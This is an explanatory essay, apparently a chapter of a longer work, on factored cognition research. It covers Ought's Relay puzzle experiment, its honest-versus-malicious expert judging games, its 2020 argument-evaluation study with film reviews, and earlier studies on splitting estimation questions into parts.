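Mosaic was built on the assumption that a tree is a good way to organise the work. Ben Goldhaber built Relay to find out what people would do without that structure. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans credit the original idea to Buck Shlegeris and say that the experiment ran from September to November 2018.

Players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing a short program. Each player had ten minutes with a shared Google document for notes and an online code editor, and then someone else took over. The relay ended when a player found the right answer, which the website could check.

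One example asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. There are more than 190 million, so listing them is a poor method. It is better to count the ways to write *n* with no part larger than *m*. Every such sum either contains *m* or doesn't, which gives

*p*(*n*, *m*) = *p*(*n*, *m* − 1) + *p*(*n* − *m*, *m*).

A player who found this rule could write it in the notes, together with the starting values, and leave. The next player would only have to turn it into a few lines of code, not understand why it works. Factored cognition depends on self-contained tasks like this one, and in a relay the players have to create them for one another.

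Ninety-eight people signed up. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, which took about 47 hours, and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans later reported 103 players and 48 hours, with the same number of solutions.

Solving four of 40 puzzles is a better result than it sounds, because many relays stopped before a capable person working alone would have finished. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that the puzzles would take one of their players 20 to 90 minutes alone. The longest relay had 41 players, and the other 39 puzzles averaged about six turns each, or an hour. Fifteen puzzles had fewer than five turns, or 40 minutes at most.

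### A bug that survived to the forty-first player

That longest relay, on a puzzle called Pandigital Step Numbers, failed after nearly seven hours of work. A step number is one in which neighbouring digits differ by 1, such as 45656, and a pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The players had to count the numbers below a very large limit that are both. Their program recorded which digits had appeared, but one line marked the first digit as absent, so 9876543210 would be treated as having no 9.

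The players made substantial progress, but the faulty line was still there when the last one left. According to Goldhaber and Evans, the program was too large and complicated for anyone to find the bug easily in ten minutes. Running it on a small case might have exposed the fault much sooner. There is only one ten-digit number of this kind, 9876543210, and a program with this bug would count none. A player could have checked that without understanding the rest of the code, if someone had suggested it.

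Ought thought three strategies were helpful. One was to create tests for subproblems. Another was to spend part of a turn preparing for the next player by organising the notes and restating the problem more simply. The third was to keep a list of tasks, marking which were good next steps and which were still too vague to start. Players also began labelling their notes with square brackets and crossing out old material so that others could see what to skip.

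In the discussion below Goldhaber and Evans's account, one player said he made the most progress when he had a well-defined job to do. One puzzle, for instance, needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and he could write that in ten minutes without understanding the full problem. On some other puzzles he found a ten-page document with no clear next step, and reading it took his whole turn. He added that finding a bug was harder to hand over, because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

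Someone else suggested telling one player in every few to only tidy the notes. The player remembered at least one group having the same idea and writing it in the document. But fuller notes aren't always better. Goldhaber and Evans compare Relay with an experiment, *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, in which people passed on strategies for using a tool. When they also tried to explain why something worked, the next person could do worse, perhaps because the explanation led her to stop experimenting too early. A mistaken theory in a Relay document might do similar harm.

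In some relays, players passed on useful work. They solved Prize Strings in three attempts by building quickly on one another's work. A Scoop of Blancmange counted as unsolved after 13 attempts, although the answer was off by only about one in the eighth decimal place. Seven people improved a heavily mathematical solution to Empty Chairs without completing it. However, the three attempts on Prize Strings took no more time than one person might have needed alone.

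### Why Relay's failures are hard to explain

The players differed greatly in skill, and Ought thought that some couldn't have solved these puzzles even with unlimited time. A relay may therefore have failed because too few of its players knew the mathematics. One strong player could also have ignored the notes and solved the puzzle alone in her ten minutes, which would have looked like a success for shared work.

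Most of the players were strangers, so they had no good way to judge how far to trust the code they received. Checking it used up their time, but if they didn't check it they risked building on someone else's mistake. Ought confirmed that players sometimes introduced bugs.

Inexperience probably mattered too. People usually needed several attempts to learn to make a small contribution and leave things in better order, instead of trying to get as far as possible themselves. Players averaged fewer than three turns each. Since a smaller number of regulars did much of the work, the typical newcomer had even fewer, and many must have left before they learned how to play. Ought responded by switching to small teams.

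Goldhaber later wrote that the experiment hadn't been especially informative about factored cognition, because the failures could have come from the choice of puzzles, the mix of players or the software. If the groups had found the puzzles easy, Ought might have gone on to hold competitions between teams to find the best strategies. He did think watching the players had taught him a good deal about designing tools for this kind of work.

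### A tree against an open page

The two programmes limit their workers differently. Relay closely resembles iteration in Ought's taxonomy, except that players can also edit what they receive. All players may read the original puzzle and all the notes, so only lack of time prevents them from understanding the whole. In Mosaic, the software hides the rest of the tree from each worker.

As a result, the same mistake causes different problems in Relay and Mosaic. Every later player on Pandigital Step Numbers could see the faulty line, but it was buried in code they had no time to study. A Mosaic worker at the root would have received only the wrong total, with much less to read and less chance of seeing where it came from. Relay also let people work however suited the puzzle, while Mosaic's users had to produce a tree even when another arrangement might have been better.

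The results don't show which structure is better, because one group read prose with colleagues in 90-second turns, while the other wrote programs with strangers in ten-minute turns. Goldhaber and Evans noted that Relay will be less relevant to factored cognition if tree-structured work turns out to be what matters for it.

### The missing control

To measure how much decomposition hurts performance, researchers need to know how the same people would have done on the same questions without it. Neither programme collected this data. The 5 to 10 minutes for an SAT question and the 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle give a rough idea of normal working time, but Ought didn't report timing a comparable group under controlled conditions. Goldhaber and Evans first say that Relay was less efficient than one person working alone, but later say only that this is "probably" true for inexperienced players,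 because they made no rigorous comparison.

A simple comparison between groups and individuals wouldn't be enough either, because Mosaic changes several things at once. People have to split the question, write down everything they want to pass on, use unfamiliar software, and work without the context that others have. Any of these could make a group slow. Ought had planned to measure the effect of missing context by comparing isolated workers with one person who does the whole breakdown, but its account of the seven sessions includes no such comparison.

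A fuller experiment on the SAT questions could use four conditions:

| Condition | What people do | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solo work | One person reads the passage and answers | The normal time and accuracy |
| Solo work in Mosaic | One person fills in every workspace, under the usual limits | The cost of splitting the question and writing everything out |
| Isolated group in Mosaic | A different person fills in each workspace, under the same limits | The extra cost of isolation |
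| Separate short attempts | Several people each get one turn on the whole question and share nothing | How often somebody succeeds without any shared work |

The last condition matters most for Relay, because if ten people with ten minutes each and no notes solve as many puzzles as a ten-person relay, the notes aren't helping.

The researchers would randomly assign people and questions to conditions, and nobody would see the same passage twice. Every condition would have the same limit on labour per question, and an unfinished answer would count as wrong. Participants would need to practise first, so that the experiment didn't mainly measure how quickly they learned the software.

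Such a study would take a lot of labour. If isolation lowered accuracy from 90% to 70%, the study would need about 60 questions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. At 1 to 2 hours of labour per question, the isolated group alone would need 60 to 120 hours, which is more than Ought spent on all seven Mosaic sessions. Detecting a smaller drop would take far more labour.

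Scoring each step separately would also help researchers see whether people fail when they split a question, answer the parts or combine the answers. Su, Cardie and Healey (2025) did this with crowd workers on multi-hop questions, which require a reader to connect several facts. The workers combined information correctly 97% of the time and answered single-step questions correctly 84% of the time, but they recognised that a question needed more than one step only 67% of the time. In a recursive system, a worker who misses this may answer immediately when they should ask for help.

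The same people answered 80% of the multi-hop questions correctly. If two separate workers each had an 84% chance of answering their part correctly and a third had a 97% chance of combining the answers correctly, the group would succeed only about 68% of the time, even if someone else had already split the question perfectly. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the accuracies carry over to new questions, so it can't replace an experiment with the group. But it shows how a group could do well on each step and still be less accurate than one person who sees everything.

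### How Ought read its own results

Ought called these "exploratory experiments". They were meant to improve the software, the strategies and the choice of questions until groups could reliably solve simple problems. Ought said that they weren't meant to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition, and it expected to remain at this exploratory stage for at least several more months.

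Ought said that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that its participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably with more practice and more time. This would have been a modest achievement, because anyone who could join the sessions could already answer such questions alone. Ought thought it probably hadn't reached the hardest part of the problem.

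The SAT trees also relied on skills that Ought eventually wanted to do without. A worker who reads a paragraph and says what it argues uses all her knowledge of English in one step. For training data, Ought wanted finer decompositions that look more like algorithms for representing and reasoning with concepts, and these would probably need many more workspaces per question. It also planned to try other subjects and slowly add participants. Stuhlmüller expected to start with longer and more frequent experiments that used contractors instead of volunteers. By the time Ought had a larger group of regular participants in 2019, it had changed the task from producing answers to judging experts' answers.

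## Experiments in which groups judged experts' answers piece by piece

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking groups to produce answers and began asking them to judge experts' answers. One of its four reasons came directly from its own experiments, in which producing an answer to any interesting question took an extremely large tree. Ought could shrink a tree by letting oracles answer whole branches and leaving only the hardest ones to ordinary participants. Somebody would then have to find the hardest branches, and the person with the best motive to look is an adversary who wins by finding a case where splitting the question fails. An experiment with well-informed oracles and an adversary is already close to one in which a judge chooses between an honest expert and a malicious one.

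Its other reasons were that checking an answer is often easier than producing it, that rebuilding what an expert or a trained model can already do is pointless, and that judgements, unlike example answers, can be used to rank a model's imperfect attempts. Ranking attempts by their similarity to an example works poorly, because changing one word can ruin an answer, while a completely reworded answer may be just as good.

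Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* explains the method with a choice between glasses and laser eye surgery. One expert advises against surgery because of possible complications. Another recommends it because it will pay for itself within ten years. The person asking can't tell who is right, and she can't assume that either expert wants to help her, since Ought assumes they care only about the score she gives them.

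She can judge answers to some easier questions, though. If she asks which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss, she can read the posts and see whose list is better. Once she has reliable answers about the Reddit posts and the most recent clinical trial, she can judge answers to a harder question, "What factors should I consider?" She can then ask how surgery and glasses compare on those factors, and finally what she should do given the comparison.

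### A judge who can't read the review

It may take years to find out whether someone should have had surgery, so Ought needed questions with known answers. It also needed experts who knew more than the judge, so it let the experts read a text that the judge was not allowed to see. In one example from the talk, the text is a Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan during the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from wood pulp and ice. The judge has never heard of the project and has to decide whether it could have worked.

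The main game in 2019 used album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork, and the root question was what the reviewer thought of the album. Two experts read the whole review and each gave an answer. One expert answered honestly, while the other tried to make the judge accept a plausible but wrong answer. The judge could read at most 650 characters, about 110 words, and could ask the experts up to six questions before choosing an answer.

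Each expert could choose which words to quote, but the words had to be in the review and the expert had to be truthful about where they appeared. Without this rule, the judge would have had only the experts' conflicting claims to rely on.

Each question the judge asked started a new game. Suppose she asks what the reviewer says about the songwriting. The honest expert replies that the reviewer admires it, and the malicious expert replies that the reviewer finds it stale and quotes the phrase "the same old tricks". A second judge then has to decide which reply is honest. She can choose at once or ask for the sentence around the quote. If she asks, the experts answer again and a third judge decides between their new answers. The game ends only when a judge chooses without asking a question.

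This arrangement directly tests the hope behind question trees, that small judgements can add up to a large one. The malicious expert can lie at every level, and each judge sees too little of the review to catch him by reading it. If the honest answer still wins consistently, the small judgements are adding up. Ought planned to make the game harder in stages, by giving the experts whole books, then all of Google, and eventually by recruiting specialists whose subject no judge could learn in a reasonable time. It also planned to move on to questions about what people should do, which have no answer in a text.

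### Two months without a verdict

Ought reported in 2019 that it hadn't yet shown the method to work reliably, even on album reviews. It gave no figure for how often the honest expert won.

One obstacle was that judging also produced large trees. In what Ought called an extreme example, 22 participants worked on a single root question for more than two months without reaching an answer. They asked 42 subquestions and worked through 195 assignments, or about 4.5 for each question in the tree. Under the rules, if every judge uses all six questions, a tree with three layers below the root has 258 subquestions, each of which needs two experts' answers and a judge.

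An unfinished tree can't show whether a strategy leads to the right answer, so Ought introduced a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree on a single path down the tree, and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. A three-layer game then needs three subquestions instead of 258.

This saving depends on the honest expert knowing which path leads to the lie. He usually should know this for a review he has read, but he might not in an obfuscated argument, where neither expert can find the flaw. Also, when the experts choose the path, a win for the honest answer no longer shows that the judges could have found that path themselves.

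Simple mistakes were another problem. Even a careful participant may misread a question or click on the wrong answer, which lets the malicious expert win without deceiving anyone. Ought concluded that it had to combine several people's answers, and looked into voting as a first step.

### Strategies that didn't emerge

Ought had expected players to discover good strategies themselves if it set the rules and told them who had won. Some interesting norms and tactics did appear, but many applied only to this game's rules or this kind of text. For example, a judge might learn that reviewers tend to give their verdict in the last paragraph, which wouldn't help her evaluate a transit plan.

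Inventing better strategies was hard for Ought's own employees too. They came to think it needed a few people concentrating fully on it, preferably with some knowledge of probability and logic. By then, participants and researchers had proposed several strategies, and Ought published four.

In Claim Validation, by Erol Can Akbaba, the judge splits each answer into separate claims. The experts supply evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better. Splitting by claim is the most natural way to break up an answer, but it can miss a lie in how the claims fit together.

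In Liam Donovan's Malicious Credences, the judge asks both experts how likely each answer is to be the better one and which parts of the answers are likely to mislead her. They must also give the evidence that would help her most. An honest expert can use this to warn her about a trap, but a malicious expert has no reason to state his real probabilities, so she still has to work out whose warnings to believe.

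Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, proposed that the judge always start by asking, "What procedure should I use to decide which of the two answers is better?" She then follows the procedure. The strategy works for any subject and needs no ingenuity from her. But the experts will propose different procedures, and choosing between them may be as hard as the original question.

The last strategy has two versions, Saunders's Factored Justification and Mati Roy's Factored Explanation. Before any judging starts, the experts write a complete argument for each answer in a standard format, with claims supported by smaller claims. The judges then check the two arguments. No judge has to think of a good question, because the experts have already broken the arguments into parts.

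Ought saw something promising in each of these strategies but thought none was sufficient alone. It decided that its staff, rather than the players, would design strategies and test them in smaller steps, beginning with trees of a single layer. It also set up a board of ten academics to review its experiments. Ought had designed Mosaic for producing answers, and it suited the new experiments badly, so Ought began work on a web app called Mosaic2. Researchers could use it to specify how participants interact and to run factored generation, factored evaluation or debates without building a separate app for each.

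### Film reviews and claim trees

The last study in the series, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* by Saunders, Ben Rachbach and four colleagues, came out in January 2020. It is much closer to Factored Justification than to the game. Experts wrote the whole argument beforehand, and the judges asked no questions. They only had to say whether one step held up.

Ought began each trial by picking a Roger Ebert film review at random. An expert read it and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and Ought used this opinion as the correct answer. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, by writing supporting subclaims and choosing quotes from the review to back each one.

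A second expert, who had also read the review, argued against the case using only rebuttal quotes. These were passages from the review that undermined a claim or showed that a supporting quote was out of context.

Ought prepared every argument at three depths. At depth 0, a judge saw only the claim. At depth 1, the judge also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 of rebuttal quotes. At depth 2, some judges saw one subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals and estimated the probability that it was true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and rebuttals and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true.

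A depth-2 tree with three subclaims has four steps, one for each subclaim and one for the inference from the subclaims to the main claim. Ought accepted a claim as true only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

Rejecting a claim when the judges reject any one step suits a setting where the expert may be lying. An expert arguing for a false claim can support most of it with genuine evidence, and the judges need to find only one false step. The rule also makes it harder for true claims to be accepted, because the judges must accept every step.

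The study had 51 trees. Ought collected at least four judgements on every step of 49 of them, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and most of its analysis covers these 49. There were 2,722 judgements in total: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. The trees had 207 steps at depth 2, an average of 4.2 steps per tree and 7.5 judgements per step.

### Working through one tree

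Several judges gave a probability for each step. To combine them, Ought took a percentile of their answers and compared it with a threshold. A low percentile gives more weight to the judges who doubted the step.

If four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. It lies a quarter of the way through the three gaps between the ranked answers, which is three-quarters of the way from 10% to 20%. If the threshold is 50%, the step fails.

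The following tree has invented judgements, with four judges on each of its four steps.

| Step | Judges' answers (%) | 1st percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim, given its subclaims | 60, 70, 90, 90 | 60.3 | 67.5 | 80 |
| Subclaim A, given its quotes | 70, 80, 90, 90 | 70.3 | 77.5 | 85 |
| Subclaim B, given its quotes | 55, 75, 80, 95 | 55.6 | 70 | 77.5 |
| Subclaim C, given its quotes | 30, 40, 80, 90 | 30.3 | 37.5 | 60 |

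With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, three steps pass. Subclaim C scores 37.5% and fails, so the group rejects the main claim, although nobody doubted the other steps much. With the 1st percentile and a threshold of 29%, subclaim C just passes and the group accepts the main claim. With the median and a threshold of 75%, the group rejects it again. Ought tried all three settings on its real data.

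The judges on subclaim C disagreed sharply. Two found the evidence convincing and two didn't. A simple average of their answers would be 60%, which hides the disagreement and is above a threshold of 50%.

### What the judges could and couldn't tell apart

Ought first checked whether participants could tell true claims from false ones without seeing the arguments, and they couldn't. At depth 0, the median answer was 50% for both true and false claims. When participants had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of 51 claims right, slightly worse than chance.

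Ought cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, because accepting a false claim is a worse mistake in supervision than rejecting a true one. Recall is the share of true claims that the group accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims it classified correctly. For each depth, Ought looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%.

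| Depth | Percentile | Threshold (%) | True claims accepted | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | False claims rejected | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 59 | 2 | 23 | 0 | 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30 | 69 | 9 | 16 | 2 | 24 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1 | 23 | 10 | 14 | 1 | 24 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, the group accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but it rejected more than half of the true claims. Its accuracy was 0.69. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, or about nine fewer correct verdicts out of 49.

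Ought chose the settings that gave the best figures after seeing the data, which can make the judges look more accurate than they were. At depth 0, for example, judges had no evidence, yet precision was perfect under the chosen settings because the group accepted only two claims and both happened to be true. At depth 2, the group accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true. Even if Ought had fixed the settings in advance, the usual 95% confidence interval for that precision would run from about 59% to nearly 100%.

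Other settings gave much weaker results at depth 2:

| Percentile | Threshold (%) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Accuracy ranged from 0.55 to 0.67 across settings that someone might reasonably have chosen beforehand. Ought found that few settings had both high precision and high accuracy, and called the method brittle. Ought had set a threshold in advance, based on earlier work, but the new experiment differed too much from that work for the threshold to be useful.

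The winning percentile at depth 2 is also odd, because with seven or eight judges the 1st percentile is practically the lowest answer anyone gave. Since a tree had about 32 judgements on average, the group accepted a claim only if hardly any of them fell below 23%. This is closer to giving every judge a veto than to the majority votes that make a tree of easy steps reliable. A veto also becomes more likely as more people judge a step, and Ought hadn't kept the number of judges per step constant.

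The results don't show that depth 2 is better than depth 1. Judges at depth 2 accepted only one more true claim and one fewer false claim. The sets of trees also differ, since there are verdicts for 51 trees at each of depths 0 and 1 but for only 49 at depth 2. Judges of the main claim could read up to 600 characters at depth 2, against 400 at depth 1, although some of the extra characters came from a fixed template and gave no information. Ought had hoped that arguments with more steps would allow better judgements, and it named the comparison between depths as some of the most interesting remaining work.

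The evidence is better for a narrower conclusion, that judges can sometimes find the bad step in an argument for a false claim. Ought took the 25th percentile for every step and looked at the step where it was lowest in each depth-2 tree. That lowest value was below 25% in nine of the 25 trees with false claims and in only one of the 24 with true claims. When a step looks very weak to the judges, the claim is probably false, but most false claims had no step that looked so weak.

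### Why judges disagreed

People gave widely different probabilities for the same step, rather than making the occasional mistakes that Ought had expected ensembling to smooth out. They also tended to believe what they read. The average answer was above 50% for most steps, including most steps where the expert considered the claim false. Some true claims seemed obviously true to everyone, but no false claim seemed obviously false to everyone, even though the experts who wrote the false claims had thought them quite clearly false.

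Ought took the disagreement as a sign that the task wasn't clear enough and suggested trying something simpler first, such as arguments about arithmetic. The judges' instructions had also changed slightly during the study in response to their feedback.

The disagreement is a serious problem for larger trees. If steps pass independently, a recall of 0.42 with 4.2 steps means that each step in a true argument passes about 81% of the time. Ought wanted to eventually use trees of depth 5, which would have 121 steps if every claim had three subclaims. Each step would then have to pass 99.4% of the time for the group to accept half of the true claims. Deeper trees may have easier steps, as Ought hoped, but the steps would have to be much easier.

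### Missing evidence and missing context

To study the mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that the group accepted and 12 true claims that it rejected. (The precision of 0.60 for this setting implies eight false claims, not nine.)

For eight of the nine false claims, judges failed to notice that part of the claim had no evidence behind it. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement was reaching the world despite China's ban on the film. According to the subclaims, the reviewer stressed the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. None of these subclaims shows that the reviewer was glad about the political statement, although together they seem to support the claim. The reviewer was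 in fact glad about the film's artistic treatment of history.

The second expert couldn't point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotes and the review contained no statement that the argument made a leap. Ought proposed letting experts write rebuttals in their own words, backed by quotes and open to rebuttal themselves. This failure may therefore be due more to the study's rules than to factored evaluation itself.

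Eight of the nine trees, mostly the same ones, also had steps that were too complicated. Judges had to weigh fine points of wording or compare evidence with a rebuttal that only partly answered it.

Context that didn't fit into a short quote was harder to deal with. One expert claimed that a film was about high-school activists and quoted the reviewer's phrases "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, one of whom had graduated from college. With *S* for the claim, *q* for the quotes and *t* for the full text, Ought describes such cases as

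P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

A judge who has read only the quotes should think the claim is probably true, while one who has read the whole review should think it is almost certainly false. Sometimes a 300-character rebuttal would have been enough, but the limit was 200. In other cases, the necessary context was spread over the whole review, which might be 5,000 characters long.

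Ensembling can't correct this. The judge who answers 60% has made no mistake given the evidence on her screen, and ten more judges who see the same evidence should give similar answers. Only better-chosen evidence, or more steps in which to present it, would change the result.

True claims had the reverse problem. In six of the 12 that the group rejected, the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect for a small tree. For example, one reviewer spent a paragraph on the troubles of a character called Ruth, who meets a racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck behind a truck belching smoke, and has the plot of her novel spoiled by a stranger in a bar. The whole paragraph makes it clear that the reviewer likes the film, but no single sentence does, so an expert who has to prove it with a few short quotes will have a weak case even though the claim is true.

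Experts' errors contributed substantially to eight of the 12 rejections. They had chosen claims that weren't clearly true, worded them badly, or added subclaims more specific than the evidence supported. Ought suggested remedies, such as having several people review each claim and tree before judging began, but hadn't tried any of them.

The study also made the task easier in ways that matter for supervision. The expert who wrote a claim also built the tree for it, and was told to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support well. The experts were Ought employees and knew what the experiment was for. The claims stayed close to the text, so they required little of the long reasoning that makes an AI system's work hard to check. Many participants judged several steps of the same tree, so they may have known more than what was on their screens. Ought tried to prevent this through scheduling,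 asked participants whether it had happened, and excluded the judgements of those who said it had.

People who had read the entire review split all the questions, so judges with limited context never had to. In the 2019 game, by contrast, finding the right question to ask had been one of the main difficulties.

### The end of the human experiments

Ought ended its 2020 account with plans for deeper trees, claims about whole collections of books, and eventually judges who could spot-check experts in fields they knew nothing about. It published no further experiments of this kind. Wei Dai commented on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), a forum post announcing the study, to ask whether this had been the final update. He found the results inconclusive and had seen no sign of the further experiments Ought had talked about, but nobody replied to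 him.

Ought had finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, before the study came out, according to its later forum post *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*. It had since built Elicit, then a tool for judgmental forecasting, which relies mainly on people's judgement because there is too little data for a statistical model. The post gives no reason for the change.

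Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (October 2020) describes factored evaluation as one of several "yet unproven" approaches and human work as too expensive for the scale Ought wanted to reach. Those remarks explain why Ought wanted to automate forecasting, but Ought didn't give them as its reason for ending the experiments, and that reason remains unknown.

Ought kept working with the underlying idea. At *AMA Ought*, its public question session in August 2022, someone asked whether anybody was still researching factored cognition. One staff member wasn't sure about anyone outside the Elicit project, and another named interested researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind. By then Elicit had become a research assistant that used language models for the small pieces of work. For example, to find out whether a study was double-blind, Elicit could break the question down until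 a model only had to check whether one paragraph mentioned a placebo.

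## Earlier research on breaking up judgements and crowd work

Long before Ought's sessions, forecasting researchers had split questions into parts to get better estimates of unknown quantities. Their studies include a comparison missing from Ought's group experiments, between people who answer the whole question and people who answer only its parts. Around 2011, computer scientists began dividing large jobs among paid strangers online.

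### Guessing a number whole or in parts

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students at the Wharton School to estimate up to five quantities, such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970. In each class, about half the students answered directly, while the rest answered a series of smaller questions. For the film question, they estimated the population, the average family size, the percentage of families with a camera, the percentage of those with a Polaroid, the number of packs each owner used and the percentage that were colour. These answers were then combined into a total by simple arithmetic.

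Two of the researchers and another professor, not the students, chose the parts and wrote the component questions. They didn't know the true answers, and they looked for parts that people would know something about.

The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. If the true value is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 both score 5, and a perfect estimate scores 1. The table gives the median score in each group of students. About 25 students answered each version.

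| Quantity | True value | Direct estimates | Estimates from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US families | 57 million | 1.3; 1.4 | 1.3; 1.2 |
| High-school dropouts in a year | 2.69 million | 5.3; 5.4; 5.9 | 2.2; 2.3; 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film | 51 million | 21.1; 10.2; 5.1 | 2.1; 7.0; 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 1.8 billion | 103.2; 18.0; 9.0 | 2.1; 7.4; 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 66.5 million | 831.3; 351.0 | 147.8; 184.7 |

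Splitting a question into parts gave significantly better estimates in nine of the 13 comparisons and a worse result in only one. It mainly prevented very large errors. For tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, against 20% of the estimates from parts. The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction, since the error in direct estimates for tobacco ranged from 9 to 103 between groups.

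Splitting a question helps people use what they know, but the postcard question shows that it can't make up for knowledge they lack. Philadelphia high schools competed for a free rock concert by sending in handwritten cards, and one component question was how many cards the average participant sent. The students answering it had little to go on, and even the estimates built from parts were typically wrong by a factor of more than 100.

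### When errors cancel and when they multiply

The dropout question shows how errors in the parts combine. Suppose the US has 200 million people, 30% of them are in education, 25% of those are in high school and 18% of those drop out in a year. Multiplying these numbers gives 2.7 million dropouts a year, which is close to the true figure.

Suppose someone puts the population at 240 million, which is 20% too high, and the share in education at 25%, which is too low by the same factor. If her other two answers are right, she still gets 2.7 million, because the errors cancel. If instead she overestimates all four parts by 20%, none of her answers looks badly wrong, but she gets 5.6 million, more than twice the truth, because 1.2<sup>4</sup> is about 2.07.

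Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log(estimate / truth) = Σ log(estimate of part / true value of part).

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of parts. Four parts, each typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, then give a total wrong by a factor of about 1.5<sup>2</sup>, or 2.25. If all four errors are in the same direction, the factor is 1.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 5. Splitting would help someone whose direct guess is usually wrong by a factor of ten, but would hurt someone who is usually within a factor of 1.5.

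In the 1975 study, the same student answered all the parts, so a tendency to guess high could affect every answer. A question tree gives the parts to different workers, which should make their errors more independent, unless the workers are copies of one model.

### Questions that splitting made worse

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that splitting helps only when the answer is both very large and very uncertain. They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper at the University of Oregon and randomly assigned them to estimate quantities either directly or from parts. Errors are again ratios, averaged with a geometric mean. The last column divides the direct error by the error from parts, so a figure above 1 means splitting helped.

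| Quantity | True value | Direct error | Error from parts | Gain from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 0.1 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 0.5 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 | 20 |
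| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.24 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 |

Splitting helped with five of the six large numbers, although the gains for shoes and trousers were small enough to be due to chance. It hurt with three of the four small numbers.

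MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly 20-fold improvement in accuracy for large numbers. They subtracted one error ratio from the other and took the median difference, 19.78. Dividing the ratios, as the table does, gives a median gain of about fourfold. It also changes their 458% increase in error for small numbers to a typical loss of about 50%. The pattern they predicted remains, but it is much weaker.

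The worst failure was the question about Argentine immigrants. People's guesses at each part varied as much as their direct guesses at the total, so the parts were no easier to estimate, and the errors in the parts weren't independent. Estimates built from the parts therefore varied much more than direct estimates. The median guess at one part, the US population, was wrong by a factor of nearly two. In a question tree, someone could look up the population, but that would remove only a small share of an error as large as 47. The wheat question, by contrast, had parts that were easier to estimate than the total, and splitting worked well.

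Splitting questions into parts prevented huge errors in some cases, but it didn't make people precise. Across all ten questions, 10.9% of direct estimates came within 10% of the truth, compared with 9.0% of estimates built from parts. People had expected 38.9% and 32.6% to be that close. Splitting made them slightly less overconfident, but their stated confidence was still far too high.

Breaking up a number can also help someone check it. As MacGregor and Armstrong admit in a footnote, the 1975 paper originally put the number of postcards at 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and later papers repeated the figure without question. Dividing it by even a million students would have shown that each student must have written 66,500 cards.

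They advise finding out how uncertain people are before splitting a question. If the question is important, a forecaster should try it on 20 people and compare how widely the estimates spread with and without the split. A worker in a question tree could do a smaller version of this by asking several helpers for a direct answer and splitting the question only if they disagree widely. This would take extra calls, and it would miss questions on which everyone makes the same mistake.

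### Stages fixed in advance

Estimation problems are unusually convenient to split up because a formula combines the parts. No formula can combine the parts of an article or a travel plan, so people must do that as well. CrowdForge, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University presented in 2011, organises this work on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks.

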